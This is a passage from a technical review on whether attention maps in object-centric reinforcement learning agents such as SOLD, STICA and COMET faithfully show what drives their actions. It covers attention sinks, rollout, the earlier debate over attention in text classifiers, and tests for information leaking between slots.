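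Even "the movement" needs more detail, because SOLD's agent samples it. Suppose the sideways component has a normal distribution with mean $\mu=-0.2$ and standard deviation $\sigma=0.3$, where negative values mean left. The arm will then move right about a quarter of the time, from the same slots and with the same attention map. No map can explain why a particular sample went right, so a testable claim has to be about the distribution.

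It also needs a contrast, since an explanation of why the arm moved left usually explains why it moved left rather than doing something else. One way to express "left rather than right" as a number is to compare how likely the distribution makes a leftward movement $a_L$ and a rightward movement $a_R$:

$$\log\frac{p(a_L)}{p(a_R)}=\frac{(a_R-\mu)^2-(a_L-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

With $a_L=-0.4$ and $a_R=0.4$, the log ratio is 1.78, so the left movement is about 5.9 times as likely as the right one. Suppose shifting the yellow cube five centimetres changes $\mu$ to $-0.05$, while the same shift of the blue cube changes it only to $-0.19$, and $\sigma$ stays the same. The log ratio falls to 0.44 for the yellow cube and 1.69 for the blue. Measured dependence is how much a chosen output changes when someone makes a stated change to a slot, an attention link or an object. Here the output is the log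 ratio, and its measured dependence is 1.33 on the yellow cube and 0.09 on the blue.

The ranking of objects by importance can change with the actions being contrasted. Whether the arm goes left or right may depend mostly on the yellow cube in its path, while whether it goes forward or stays still may depend mostly on how far away the green cube is. The attention map is the same for both questions, so in such a case it cannot rank the objects correctly for both.

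With these details filled in, the remark about the green cube becomes roughly the claim that, at this step, moving the green cube five centimetres changes the log ratio of left to right by more than moving either distractor the same distance. This claim could easily be false. With the invented numbers above, it would be false if moving the green cube changed the ratio by less than 1.33.

### Which computation made the decision

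A precise claim can still concern the wrong network. In SOLD, a map of the actor concerns the network that chose the movement, but it leaves out the imagined sequences from which the actor learned. The actor does not run the world model forward when it acts, so an arm steering around the yellow cube does not show that the agent foresees a collision. The actor may have learned to steer that way because the world model predicted many collisions during training. Finding out which objects shaped those predictions would require studying the world model, the reward predictor and the critic during training.

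An agent that plans at the moment of decision is harder to explain with one map. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026) introduced ObjectZero, which, like COMET, combines slots with a tree search. The search starts at the root of the tree, which represents the current scene, and simulates what follows from the candidate actions. It adds up the predicted rewards along each path, uses the value network to estimate the rewards after the path ends, and discards weaker candidates as it goes.

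Suppose the policy network in such an agent gives left a probability of 0.7, but the simulated pushes to the left keep running into the yellow cube. The search may then choose right. A map of the policy network at the root would be about a preference for left that the agent overruled. A map of the value network at the root would be about the estimate for the current scene, which does not compare left with right. The collisions that led the search to choose right happened in simulated states further down the tree, where the networks ran again on predicted slots.

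ObjectZero doesn't offer even a root map of this kind. Its policy, value and reward models are graph networks. For each slot, a small network processes the slot's pairings with all the others, and a second network combines the results into one vector. The model adds up these vectors and passes the sum through a final network. No output token divides a total weight of one among the slots. The pictures labelled "attention maps" in the paper come from the slot encoder, so they show perceptual attention.

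*Slot-MPC* is an awkward case because it contains a network that looks like an actor with decision attention. A learned action token attends to the slots and produces a proposed action. The agent applies this network repeatedly to predicted slots to build a starting sequence of 8 or 15 actions, depending on the task. It then adjusts the sequence by gradient descent through the world model to bring the predicted final slots closer to the slots of a goal image. It carries out the first action and plans again. Attention in the proposal network can explain only the starting sequence, and the executed action also depends on the goal image, which that network doesn't receive.

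How much this matters in practice depends on how far the planner moves the proposal, which may not be far. The planner takes only three gradient steps, with a step size of 0.001. In the paper's ablation, removing planning left the success rate unchanged on two Meta-World tasks, at 64 and 52 percent. On two harder tasks, success fell from 42 to 36 percent and from 22 to 18 percent, or by three and two successes over 50 episodes. When planning started from zeros instead of the learned proposal, success on both harder tasks dropped to zero. So the proposal seems to account for most of the agent's success, though similar success rates don't prove that the actions were similar. Someone who wanted to use a map of the proposal network would first need to compare the proposed and executed actions.

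Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) tried decision attention and dropped it. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* describes their agent, OC-STORM, which gets its object vectors from a pretrained segmentation model and a handful of annotated frames instead of Slot Attention. In Pong, a policy with attention over objects learned to return the ball as quickly as a plain feed-forward policy but was much slower to learn to score. Zhang and colleagues chose the plain network for both the actor and the critic. This is weak evidence against attention-based actors in general, because they compared the two designs on only two games and SOLD's results show that such an actor can work well.

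OC-STORM's world model uses attention over objects to predict reward and the end of an episode. One could plot an attention map for either prediction, and in Pong the reward map might show that the prediction draws on the ball. This map would describe what the agent expects to be rewarded for. The network that moves the paddle has no attention weights to compare it with.

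## Why weight and dependence can differ

An actor can give a slot most of its attention and still choose nearly the same movement whatever the slot contains. A slot with a small weight can also determine the movement. Both follow from the way a transformer uses its attention weights, and can occur even when the agent works properly and the attention map is drawn correctly.

### What the weight multiplies

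Attention multiplies each weight by a value vector, but an attention map shows only the weights. For simplicity, we can consider a single attention head in the running scene and treat each value as one number that contributes to the arm's sideways movement.

| Slot | Weight | Value | Contribution | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cube (distractor) | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 2.7% |
| Green cube (target) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.200 | 77.8% |
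| Arm | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 19.5% |

The contributions sum to the head's output, 0.257. An attention map of this head would show the blue cube 3.5 times as bright as the green one, although the blue cube supplies less than 3 percent of the output.

Real values are vectors, so the natural correction is to account for their length. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues did this for BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020). For each token, they multiplied the attention weight by the length of the transformed value vector, which gives the size of what the token adds to the head's output. Over 992 Wikipedia passages, the lengths within a head typically varied by about 22 percent around their mean, which would distort a map only mildly. In the most variable head, however, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so a weight of 0.7 on the shortest vector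 adds less than a weight of 0.06 on the longest. The hundredfold gap in the example above is larger still, so it illustrates the mechanism rather than a typical case.

The large mismatches in BERT occurred mostly on a few kinds of token. The marker that separates two passages received very high weights but had short value vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for this marker and −0.06 for ordinary words. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports a related bias in the language model GPT-2, where tokens with low attention can have much longer value vectors. An attention map of SOLD's actor would have the same mismatch if any of its slots acted like BERT's separator.

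The length of the vector a slot adds does not determine the slot's influence. A slot can add a long vector in a direction that has no effect on the later layers, or two slots can add long vectors that cancel.

### Attention with nowhere useful to go

A network can give a high weight to a token that contributes almost nothing. The usual explanation is the softmax, which forces the weights to sum to one. For example, a head that has learned to steer the arm around cubes blocking its path still has to distribute its full weight when no cube is in the way. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that standard attention has no natural "null" option. Trained networks often put the surplus weight on a token with a very small value vector, called an attention sink. In language models, the sink is usually the first token, according to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention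 Layers* (2026).

In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that, for one simple task, a softmax network must put heavy attention on a token that has no content, called an attention sink. Each sequence begins with such a token and contains one trigger token at a random position. At the trigger, the network must output the average of the tokens so far, leaving out the first. Everywhere else it must output zero. If a one-layer network gave ordinary tokens noticeable weight at the other positions, it could output zero only by making their value vectors nearly zero, but then it could not output their average at the trigger. So any one-layer softmax network with a small enough error must put almost all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger. In a deeper network, at least one layer must do so at some position. A variant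 of attention whose weights need not sum to one solves the task without a sink. Ran-Milo also trained networks on the task, and their behavior was consistent with the proofs.

SOLD's actor uses softmax attention, so the same constraint applies to its heads. Sinks also occur in language models that use ALiBi, as SOLD does. The most convenient sinks would be the current frame's register tokens and the output token itself, because their starting values never change and the recency bias does not penalise them. Surplus attention there would distort the map little, but the map wouldn't show how much of the total the slots received. A slot could also become a sink. The table's slot changes little from frame to frame, and if it became a sink, the whole table would light up in the map. An empty slot acting as a sink would barely be visible. Mosbach and colleagues don't report how much attention the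 register tokens receive. The distractors are dark in the sequences they show, so the distractor slots don't appear to be sinks there.

### Weights without a sign

Attention weights are never negative, so a map of them can't distinguish an object that attracts the arm from one that repels it. Suppose the goal marker lies to the left, the yellow cube blocks the way there, and one head gives each a weight of 0.4. The marker's value is −1.0 (left) and the cube's is 0.9 (right), so their contributions, −0.40 and 0.36, nearly cancel. The map shows the two objects as equally bright, so a reader would have to guess which one is the goal from knowledge of the task.

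Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector doesn't restore the sign, since lengths are never negative either. Attention rollout doesn't restore it because it only multiplies and adds non-negative numbers. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout in image classifiers therefore estimates what reaches the output token regardless of which class scores highest. For an agent, the sign of an object's influence likewise depends on the chosen contrast, which isn't part of the rollout calculation.

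### Routes through the rest of the network

At every layer, rollout gives equal weight to the attention step's output and the vector it is added to, whatever their sizes. If the output token's vector has length 10 and the attention step adds a vector of length 1, rollout attributes half of the result to attention.

*LIG* (2026), which proposes a way to trace contributions within a layer, criticises rollout for ignoring the feed-forward networks. In a robot, for example, a feed-forward network might pass on the yellow cube's position only when the cube is within ten centimetres of the arm. Moving the cube slightly sideways would then have no effect on the arm's movement at eleven centimetres, but could change it a lot at nine. The attention weights, and so the rollout, could be almost the same at both distances.

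Register tokens add another complication. Suppose a register token attends equally to six slots, but only the goal marker has a long value vector in that head. The register token then holds little except the marker's position. If the output token attends to the register token, rollout divides the credit equally among the six slots, giving the distractors too much and the marker too little.

*Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) uses attention to choose which patches of an image a small device should send to a server for classification. Choosing patches by rollout gave lower accuracy than choosing them by the last layer's attention, except when the device sent only a small fraction of the patches. The paper attributes this to noise that rollout accumulates from the early layers. It also finds that attention in the final layers drifts towards the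 background. Applying rollout to only a selected range of layers gave better results. The experiment measures how useful the patches are for classification, which isn't quite faithfulness, but it suggests that including every layer can make a map worse.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods for explaining image classifiers. On the one classifier to which rollout applied, its maps were stable under small changes to the image but poor at locating the labelled object. Locating the object tests whether a map is plausible more than whether it is faithful to the classifier. Even so, a robot's attention map can look steady from frame to frame without being informative.

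### Slots that carry information about other objects

In SOLD, one slot's vector may depend on several objects, because the slots exchange information in the encoder and the world model, and the actor's layers then mix them again. Even correctly identifying which slots the movement depends on may therefore not show which objects it depends on.

A slot may carry information that the decoder doesn't use but the actor does. The sharp masks therefore don't establish that each slot isolates the information about its own object, although Mosbach and colleagues take them as evidence that it does.

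Rollout can roughly trace exchanges inside the actor, since they pass through the actor's attention matrices. It can't trace exchanges in the encoder, because the calculation starts from the finished slots.

### Weights that depend on age

SOLD's recency bias can make old frames look less important in an attention map than they are. A slot with a lower weight contributes less to the head that assigns the weight, but a later layer can combine heads in ways that make old frames matter more.

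Two heads might attend only to the green cube's slots over 22 frames, with values that encode the cube's position. The head with the steeper slope gives 0.9 of its attention to the current frame and 0.1 to the 21 earlier frames combined. The other head's slope is close to zero, so it gives each frame about 0.045. If a later layer subtracts the second head's output from the first's, the difference measures how far the cube has moved from its recent average position. Shifting the cube five centimetres in the current frame changes this difference by about 4.3 centimetres, and the same shift in all the earlier frames changes it by the same amount in the opposite direction.

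In a map that averages the two heads, the current cube has a weight of 0.47 and each earlier one about 0.025. A strip of separate frames encourages the reader to compare them one at a time, which makes the past look almost irrelevant. In this case, adding the earlier frames' weights together would correct that impression, since they total 0.53.

### When the right answer depends on the distractors

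SOLD's odd-one-out tasks combine several of these problems. In a Push-Distinct scene with one green cube and two blue ones, an attention map looks right if the arm, the green cube and the goal marker are bright and both blue cubes are dark.

But the green cube is the target only because the other two cubes are the same colour. If one of the blue cubes were painted green, the remaining blue cube would become the target, and a competent actor should choose it even though the attention map for the original scene gave it little weight. The repainted scene is ordinary for this task, so a strange input would not explain the change in behaviour. Moving a blue cube elsewhere on the table should make no difference unless it ends up in the way. The choice depends on the distractors' colours and hardly at all on their positions, a difference that a single number per slot cannot express.

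An actor can solve the task and still produce this map. In its first layer, each cube's slot could attend to the other cubes, compare their colours with its own and store the result in its own vector. In the last layer, the output token then only needs to find the slot marked as different. In a simplified example without the arm and the marker, each cube's slot gives itself 0.2 of its first-layer attention and each of the other two cubes 0.4, while the output token attends to all three equally. In the last layer, the output token gives the green cube 0.9 and each blue cube 0.05. A last-layer map therefore shows almost only the green cube, while rollout gives it 0.48 and each blue cube 0.26.

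So rollout recovers part of the comparison, which is an advantage over the last layer. However, it would give the same result if the slots had exchanged positions instead of colours. It would also miss any part of the comparison that happened in the encoder, though the comparison is less likely to happen there because no reward signal trains the encoder to single out the odd cube.

The last-layer map omits the blue cubes, which may well be irrelevant to whether the agent pushes the green cube from the left or the right. But the choice between pushing the green cube and pushing a blue one depends partly on the blue cubes, so the map is incomplete for that choice. An observer who expects only the target to be bright would approve of the last-layer map and might mistake the brighter distractors in the rollout map for a sign of confusion.

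### The dispute over attention in text classifiers

Researchers had argued about how weight relates to dependence for years before SOLD, mostly using networks that classify text. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started the best-known exchange. In its main network, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) processed the text in both directions and produced one vector per word. An attention layer took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction.

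They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of each word's importance: the gradient of the prediction, and the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 for gradients and about 0.3 for deletion. Agreement was much better in a simpler network where each vector depended on a single word, with a τ of about 0.65 for gradients on the same reviews.

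Jain and Wallace then kept the word vectors fixed and changed the weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. They often found such weights. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", yet the prediction was practically the same. They argued that a heat map can't show why a network made a prediction if a very different heat map goes with the same prediction. There were exceptions, such as detecting diabetes in hospital records, where changing the weights did alter the predictions for patients who had the disease, probably because a few words were decisive.

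Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether the weights at least rank the vectors entering the attention layer by how much they affect the output. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and ran the final layer again. Some of their networks attended over whole sentences, averaging 4 to 16 per document depending on the dataset, which is close to the number of slots in a frame. In these networks, removing the most attended sentence usually changed the output more than removing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two sentences had nearly equal weights. But in 84 to 90 percent of documents, neither removal changed the predicted class. Serrano and Smith think this is partly because several sentences can each be enough to identify the topic.

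They also removed items one at a time, ranked by either gradient or attention, until the predicted class changed. In every network whose encoder mixed information between words or sentences, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ranking by attention did. When they left out the encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Together with the results from Jain and Wallace's simpler network, this is good evidence that mixing before the attention layer is a major cause of the problem.

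Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the alternative weights. A network's attention layer and its other layers learn together, so the network would not have produced weights that someone inserts afterwards, separately for each text. A classifier with two classes also reduces its whole input to one number, and many different sets of attention weights over a 179-word review can produce the same number. Finally, they argued that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false.

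Some of the earlier datasets were unsuitable for testing whether attention explains a model's decisions. When Wiegreffe and Pinter made all attention weights equal, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) on one set of news articles fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The network hardly needed attention for that task, so studying its attention weights could not resolve the question. On the diabetes records, by contrast, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

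They then trained complete networks to imitate the original's predictions with attention as different as possible. This was harder than changing the weights text by text, but it worked to a considerable extent. On the film reviews, one network's predictions differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average, while its attention differed by 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.69. Jain and Wallace's conclusion therefore held in a weaker form. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, still summarises it as showing that a model's output does not uniquely identify its attention weights.

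Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence in favour of attention came from a simple network that processed each word alone and used weights supplied from outside. On the film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend differently. So the original weights contain information about which words matter for the task. But the original network's predictions may not have depended on those words to the same degree, since the test showed only that the weights were useful to a different network.

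Later work tried to repair attention or test its other properties. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) argued that the vectors in recurrent networks drift too far from the words they are supposed to represent. One of their remedies is to penalize, during training, the distance between each word's original vector and the vector the attention layer receives. A similar penalty might be possible for slots, but it would discourage them from exchanging information, which an odd-one-out task may need them to do.

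Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, examined the direction of influence. They removed the feature with the largest weight and checked whether the model's confidence in its answer fell, as it should if the feature supported the answer. The table gives the percentage of cases where the direction was wrong.

| Score for each feature | Yelp reviews | News articles | Questions about images |
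|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31 | 28 | 40 |
| Weight × gradient | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15 | 7 | 25 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor result for plain attention largely to its lack of a sign. The last row suggests a second cause, because multiplying by the size of the gradient leaves every score positive yet reduces the errors at least as much as adding the sign does. Presumably attention is often high on a feature with little influence, and removing such a feature can slightly raise or lower the confidence.

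Naim and Asher (2024) later defended attention in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, arguing that the formal case against attention weights contains errors. They isolate the part of an attention matrix that affects the output, which they call efficient attention, and report that it has a causal role in context-dependent predictions. This is compatible with most of the criticism, because the matrix people usually plot also includes the part that doesn't affect the output.

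### From hundreds of words to a few slots

Some of these objections are weaker when the inputs are slots. There are far fewer ways to rearrange the weights over eight slots than over the words of a long review, and the slots for a cube and a table presumably differ more than the vectors of neighbouring words in a recurrent network. SOLD's actor also outputs eight numbers, so alternative weights would have to preserve all of them rather than a single score. Most removals left the predicted class unchanged, but this matters less for an actor, because its continuous output can reflect small effects.

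These advantages shrink when the actor attends over a long history with many near-copies of the same objects. Moving weight from the green cube in frame 21 to the green cube in frame 20 may change the decision very little. This is mostly harmless if the reader only wants to know which objects matter, because the weight stays with the same cube. But it is a serious problem for claims about memory, such as the claim that the actor retrieves the goal's position from one particular frame.

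The objection about mixing carries over almost entirely, since SOLD's slots exchange information both before and inside the actor. The objection about sign does too. Several of the image models that Liu and colleagues tested attend over regions picked out by an object detector, which is the closest any of these experiments comes to slots. For two of those models, plain attention got the direction wrong about 40 percent of the time. Serrano and Smith's sentence-level networks show that attention can rank inputs unreliably even when there are few of them. Liu and colleagues also found that errors of direction became more common as they added layers to their text classifiers. If that holds for actors, SOLD's four attention layers are more prone to these errors than COMET's one, though text classifiers alone are weak evidence about either model.

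Since 2025, some researchers have used attention as data for predicting an explanation instead of asking whether it is one. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats the weights of a language model's different heads as features and learns to combine them to predict how removing part of the input changes the output. Its predictions were about as good as those of methods that need much more computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) takes a similar approach to regions of an image in a model that reasons about the image in text. Its intuitive explanation for why this works is that the weight scales how much of a region's signal can enter the calculation, so regions with larger weights should tend to have larger effects.

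The same approach could work for a slot-based actor. SOLD has four layers of eight heads, so the output token gives each slot 32 attention weights, which the usual map reduces to one. A learned combination could give a small coefficient to heads that mostly attend to a sink, and a negative one to a head that tracks obstacles when explaining whether the arm moves towards them. But it would have to be learned from measured effects of changing slots, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for scenes unlike those used for the measurements.

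## Checking what each slot contains

An attention map shows each slot's weight over that slot's mask, but the actor receives the slot vectors, not the masks. A mask shows only where the decoder relied on a vector to redraw the image, and the vector can hold more information than the mask suggests. Suppose a researcher replaces the blue distractor's slot and the arm changes course. If that slot also encodes the green cube's position, the researcher would mistake dependence on the cube for dependence on the distractor. A vector can also hold less than its mask suggests, for instance if the decoder draws a crisp goal marker from a slot that encodes the marker's position only roughly. Researchers therefore need to check what the slots contain before any test of decision attention.

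The vectors to check are the ones the policy network receives, and these differ between agents. In SOLD, they are the encoder's slots. STICA converts each slot into 16 probability distributions over eight categories, and its policy network receives samples from them. In COMET, a two-layer transformer mixes the current slots with one another and with earlier slots before the policy network receives them. So even if a slot from COMET's encoder describes only one object, the corresponding input to the policy network may also contain information about others.

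### Two leakage tests

Leakage here means that the slot whose mask covers object A carries information about object B. One way to look for it is to train a small network to predict B's position from A's slot, using scenes where the simulator supplies the true positions. On scenes held back from training, the score is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum\lVert p_B-\hat p_B\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert p_B-\bar p_B\rVert^2}$$

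where $p_B$ is the true position, $\hat p_B$ the prediction and $\bar p_B$ the average position. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

A high score can occur without leakage when the objects' positions are correlated. In recordings of a trained agent, the arm is usually near the green cube, so the arm's position alone gives a good guess at the cube's. Placing the objects at random removes most of this problem. A second predictor that receives only the true position of the slot's own object measures what remains. If the blue cube's slot gives an $R^2$ of 0.30 for the green cube's position and the blue cube's true position alone gives 0.05, the difference of 0.25 is the evidence of leakage.

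The same method can show whether a slot describes its own object. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues trained a two-layer network to identify objects in YouTube videos from their slots (*Dual-State Slot Attention*, 2026). With the best slots they tested, the network's first guess was right 28.4 percent of the time. Coloured cubes are much easier to identify than objects in real videos, but the result is a reason not to assume that a slot encodes everything a person can see inside its mask.

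The other test moves B in the simulator and measures how far A's slot moves:

$$\ell_{A\leftarrow B}=\frac{\text{mean}\,\lVert z_A^{\text{B moved}}-z_A\rVert}{\text{mean}\,\lVert z_A^{\text{repeat}}-z_A\rVert}$$

$z_A$ is A's slot in the original scene, and the denominator is the change between repeated encodings of that scene. A ratio near 1 means no detectable leakage. In STICA, repeated encodings differ because the policy's inputs are random samples. SOLD learns fixed starting values for its slots, so encoding the same frame twice should give the same vectors and a denominator of zero. A better denominator for SOLD is how far the slot drifts over several frames in which nothing moves.

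Moving A by the same distance also helps, for comparison. Suppose A's slot shifts by 0.4 when B moves, by 0.1 between repeats and by 5.0 when A moves. The leak is then four times the noise but only 8 percent of the slot's response to its own object. B must not cover A or cast a shadow on it, before or after the move, because that would change A's own pixels. The test also has to match slots by their masks, since an object may be assigned to a different slot the second time.

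Neither test shows that the actor uses the leaked information. The actor may ignore the direction of a large shift yet be strongly affected by a small one. A simple predictor can also miss information that a four-layer actor could extract. The tests can establish whether the object names on a map are safe to use.

### Slot faults in SOLD, STICA and COMET

The published evidence on these three agents comes mostly from inspecting masks and reconstructions, which can reveal gross faults but not subtle leaks.

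SOLD divides the robot differently depending on the task. Mosbach and colleagues show two slots for parts of the robot when it presses a button and three when it hammers a nail. In two simpler control tasks, one with a cart and pole and the other with a finger that spins a target, each object shares a slot with its shadow. This grouping makes sense for reconstruction because an object and its shadow move together, but it means a slot can cover pixels some distance from the object.

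A more serious fault appeared when they froze the encoder after pretraining. It had been trained on videos of random robot movements, which rarely lift a block off the table. When the trained agent lifted a blue block, the frozen encoder merged it with the blue parts of the robot arm, and the reconstruction showed a piece of arm between the gripper's fingers. SOLD's usual encoder, which keeps training, reconstructed the same sequence accurately, so the fault doesn't affect SOLD's published maps. The frozen encoder's failure shows that slots that separate objects cleanly in random scenes can fail to do so in the scenes a skilled agent creates, so a leakage test should include those scenes.

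COMET keeps its encoders frozen. The encoders for its block-lifting, cube-pushing and shooting tasks were trained on images from a random policy. Vakhitov and colleagues report that the encoder sometimes puts the cube and the background into one slot, and they suggest this is the likely reason for COMET's moderate results on lifting and pushing. In a task where the agent pushes one square among others, the slots became inconsistent with those from earlier steps when objects came close together. In two robot tasks, the arm occupies several slots.

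For STICA, the evidence of leakage comes from a weakened version of the agent. Nishimoto and Matsubara removed the separate background vector, and an ordinary slot took over the background. That slot's reconstruction contained faint traces of the objects, and the objects' slots contained faint traces of the background. The policy and value networks of this version also attended to the background, and they suggest that the networks "accidentally exploit" the object information in it. This is a reasonable guess, but Nishimoto and Matsubara didn't test whether the networks used the traces.

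The full version of STICA can't leak in this way. Its background vector is the same at every time step, so it can't record where a moving object is, and the policy network doesn't receive it. Leakage between the objects' slots is still possible. STICA has five slots, and in scenes with fewer objects the spare ones represent something irrelevant, such as the horizon. In one sequence, a purple cube disappeared and a blue circle then moved to a different slot. Nishimoto and Matsubara consider this harmless because the slots have no order. They are right about the policy network, but the switch can mislead a person who follows "slot 4" from frame to frame.

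### Contact and occlusion

Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring leakage in a working agent, in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*. Their agent, DLPWM, represents objects with "particles" instead of slots, each with separate entries for position, depth, scale, transparency and appearance. They trained the agent to lift a cube and averaged the changes in the object vectors around 39 moments of contact between the arm and the cube, across 10 episodes.

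The position, scale and appearance entries in the vectors began to shift about ten frames before contact, when only the arm was moving. They should have changed only once the arm started to move the cube. The shift in position matters most, because that entry is supposed to be the object's location in the image. Occlusion may explain part of the effect, since an approaching arm can cover some of the cube, and the experiment didn't control for this.

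DLPWM's policies learned to reach the cube but struggled to grasp and lift it, and they did worse than DreamerV3. Ferraro and colleagues suspect that the disturbed vectors are partly to blame but haven't tested this. Unlike SOLD, DLPWM doesn't use Slot Attention, so its results apply to SOLD only by analogy. If SOLD's slots behave similarly, its maps are least reliable just before contact, when an observer would most like to know what the arm is responding to.

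Objects that disappear from view create a different problem, which Tran and colleagues trace to a step in Slot Attention. After the slots compete for each image location, Slot Attention divides each slot's weights by their total, so that the slot receives a weighted mean. This division removes the difference between a slot that won its locations and one that got almost no weight there.

Suppose the arm hides the green cube and covers 50 image locations. At each of these locations, the arm's slot has a weight of 0.9 and the cube's slot has a weight of 0.02. For simplicity, both have zero weight elsewhere. The arm's weights total 45 and the cube's total 1. Dividing each weight by its slot's total gives both slots a weight of 0.02 at each of the 50 locations, so both receive the same update, the average of the arm's features. The gated recurrent unit may learn to discount this update. If it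 doesn't, the cube's slot gradually accumulates information about the arm.

Tran and colleagues' correction multiplies each divided weight by the square root of the original one. In the example, this shrinks the cube's update to 14 percent of its former size and the arm's to 95 percent. On MOVi-D, a set of synthetic videos with many objects, the correction raised a segmentation score for whole videos from 37.7 to 48.7. On the simpler MOVi-C, adding it to an otherwise standard model raised the same score from 53.3 to 71.2 but lowered the foreground-only version from 65.5 to 57.6. So the division does seem to cause problems in video models, but correcting it alone doesn't fully solve them.

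SOLD, STICA and COMET all use encoders based on Slot Attention, but none of these experiments involved an agent. The mechanism may explain why SOLD's actor attends to an old slot for the hidden goal sphere in the Push map. The sphere's current slot may have lost the goal's position. Mosbach and colleagues show that SOLD's world model predicts the hidden sphere accurately, but those predictions run without new images, so the encoder cannot corrupt the slot. Training a predictor to recover the goal's position from the sphere's current slot would help show whether that information is lost.

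### Does competition keep slots clean?

Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026) argue in *More Structure, Not More Capacity* that competition between slots limits leakage. Their encoder compresses 196 image patches per camera into seven slots. Because the slots compete for each patch, no slot can take in the whole image, and their limited space goes to coherent regions. In one example, a single slot takes 122 patches, mostly table, while smaller slots fit the cube and the goal closely.

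A policy that learned to pick up a cube by imitating demonstrations succeeded 55.0 percent of the time on new placements of the cube and goal when its input was slots. It succeeded 32.6 percent of the time with one overall feature vector per camera and 31.7 percent with a coarse grid of patches. The grid had more than twice as many vectors as the slot input, so the number of vectors doesn't explain the slots' advantage.

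This is good evidence that slots organise information usefully, but Li and colleagues didn't measure leakage. Competition restricts which patches a slot draws on, but doesn't affect what each patch already contains. Their patches come from a vision transformer, in which every patch has attended to all the others before the slots compete. A patch on the blue cube can therefore carry information about the green one, and the blue cube's slot can receive it while attending only to the blue cube. This kind of leakage is less likely in SOLD, whose convolutional encoder mixes distant locations less freely. Competition probably does prevent the crudest leaks, where one slot covers two objects.

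Li and colleagues also found a case where slots held too little information. On a harder task, stacking one cube on another, the policy succeeded 5.3 percent of the time, and in 144 of 200 episodes it never grasped the cube. They attribute this to the arm hiding the cube from one camera, since their encoder processes each image separately and keeps no record of where the cube was.

### Slot quality and success

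An agent's success shows that its slots are clean only if faulty slots reliably ruin performance. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It took one encoder at different stages of its training, trained a world model on each version's slots, and used the same planner throughout. On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose, planning success correlated very strongly with two measures of mask quality ($r=0.96$ and $0.94$), but the gains levelled off once the masks were good.

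However, an agent using a second encoder with visibly poor slots, which split objects and bled into one another, still succeeded 74.7 percent of the time, compared with 84.7 percent for the good slots. When Nazirjonov and colleagues gave the poor encoder's world model the agent's own measured state and trained it to predict masked slots from the rest, success rose to 85.3 percent. An agent can therefore plan well with slots that would make an attention map misleading. The correlation is also weaker evidence about leakage than it appears, because an encoder improves in many ways as it trains, and both measures assess the slots' masks, not their vectors.

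The measures themselves can miss errors. In a second task, with a large robot arm and one small cube, the arm dominated both scores, and the cube, which was the object that mattered, contributed little. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Slots Compete* that one of the two measures, the foreground adjusted Rand index, favours encoders that divide a scene too coarsely. Merging overlapping slots raised it from 32.24 to 64.11 on one dataset, and they left it out of their main results because of this bias. An encoder that merges objects may therefore still score highly.

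### Reading a map when slots are faulty

| Fault | Effect on the map | Safer reading |
|---|---|---|
| Split: one object fills several slots | The object's brightness depends on how many slots it fills | Treat the parts as one object and change them together |
| Merged: one slot covers several objects | All of them light up together | Name the whole group, and move its members separately in the simulator |
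| Swapped: an object changes slot | A weight tracked by slot number passes to another object | Label the slots again in every frame |
| Empty: a slot has almost no mask | Its weight is nearly invisible | Print the weight, and check whether the slot encodes a hidden object |
| Leaking: a slot encodes an object outside its mask | The wrong object lights up | Treat the map as one of slots, and test objects by moving them |

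Adding up the weights of an object split across several slots doesn't fully correct the map. In the first example of attention weights, the arm and the green cube each had a score of 2 and a weight of 0.36. If the arm fills three slots, each with a score of 2, the softmax gives each of them 0.21. The arm's total rises to 0.63 and the green cube's weight falls to 0.21, though no score has changed. A trained actor may compensate for this, but either way it is unsafe to compare the arm's brightness between a scene where it fills one slot and a scene where it fills three.

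Some splits are easy to detect. Chatzisavvas and colleagues compare the perceptual attention of two slots, $p$ and $q$, over all image locations $n$:

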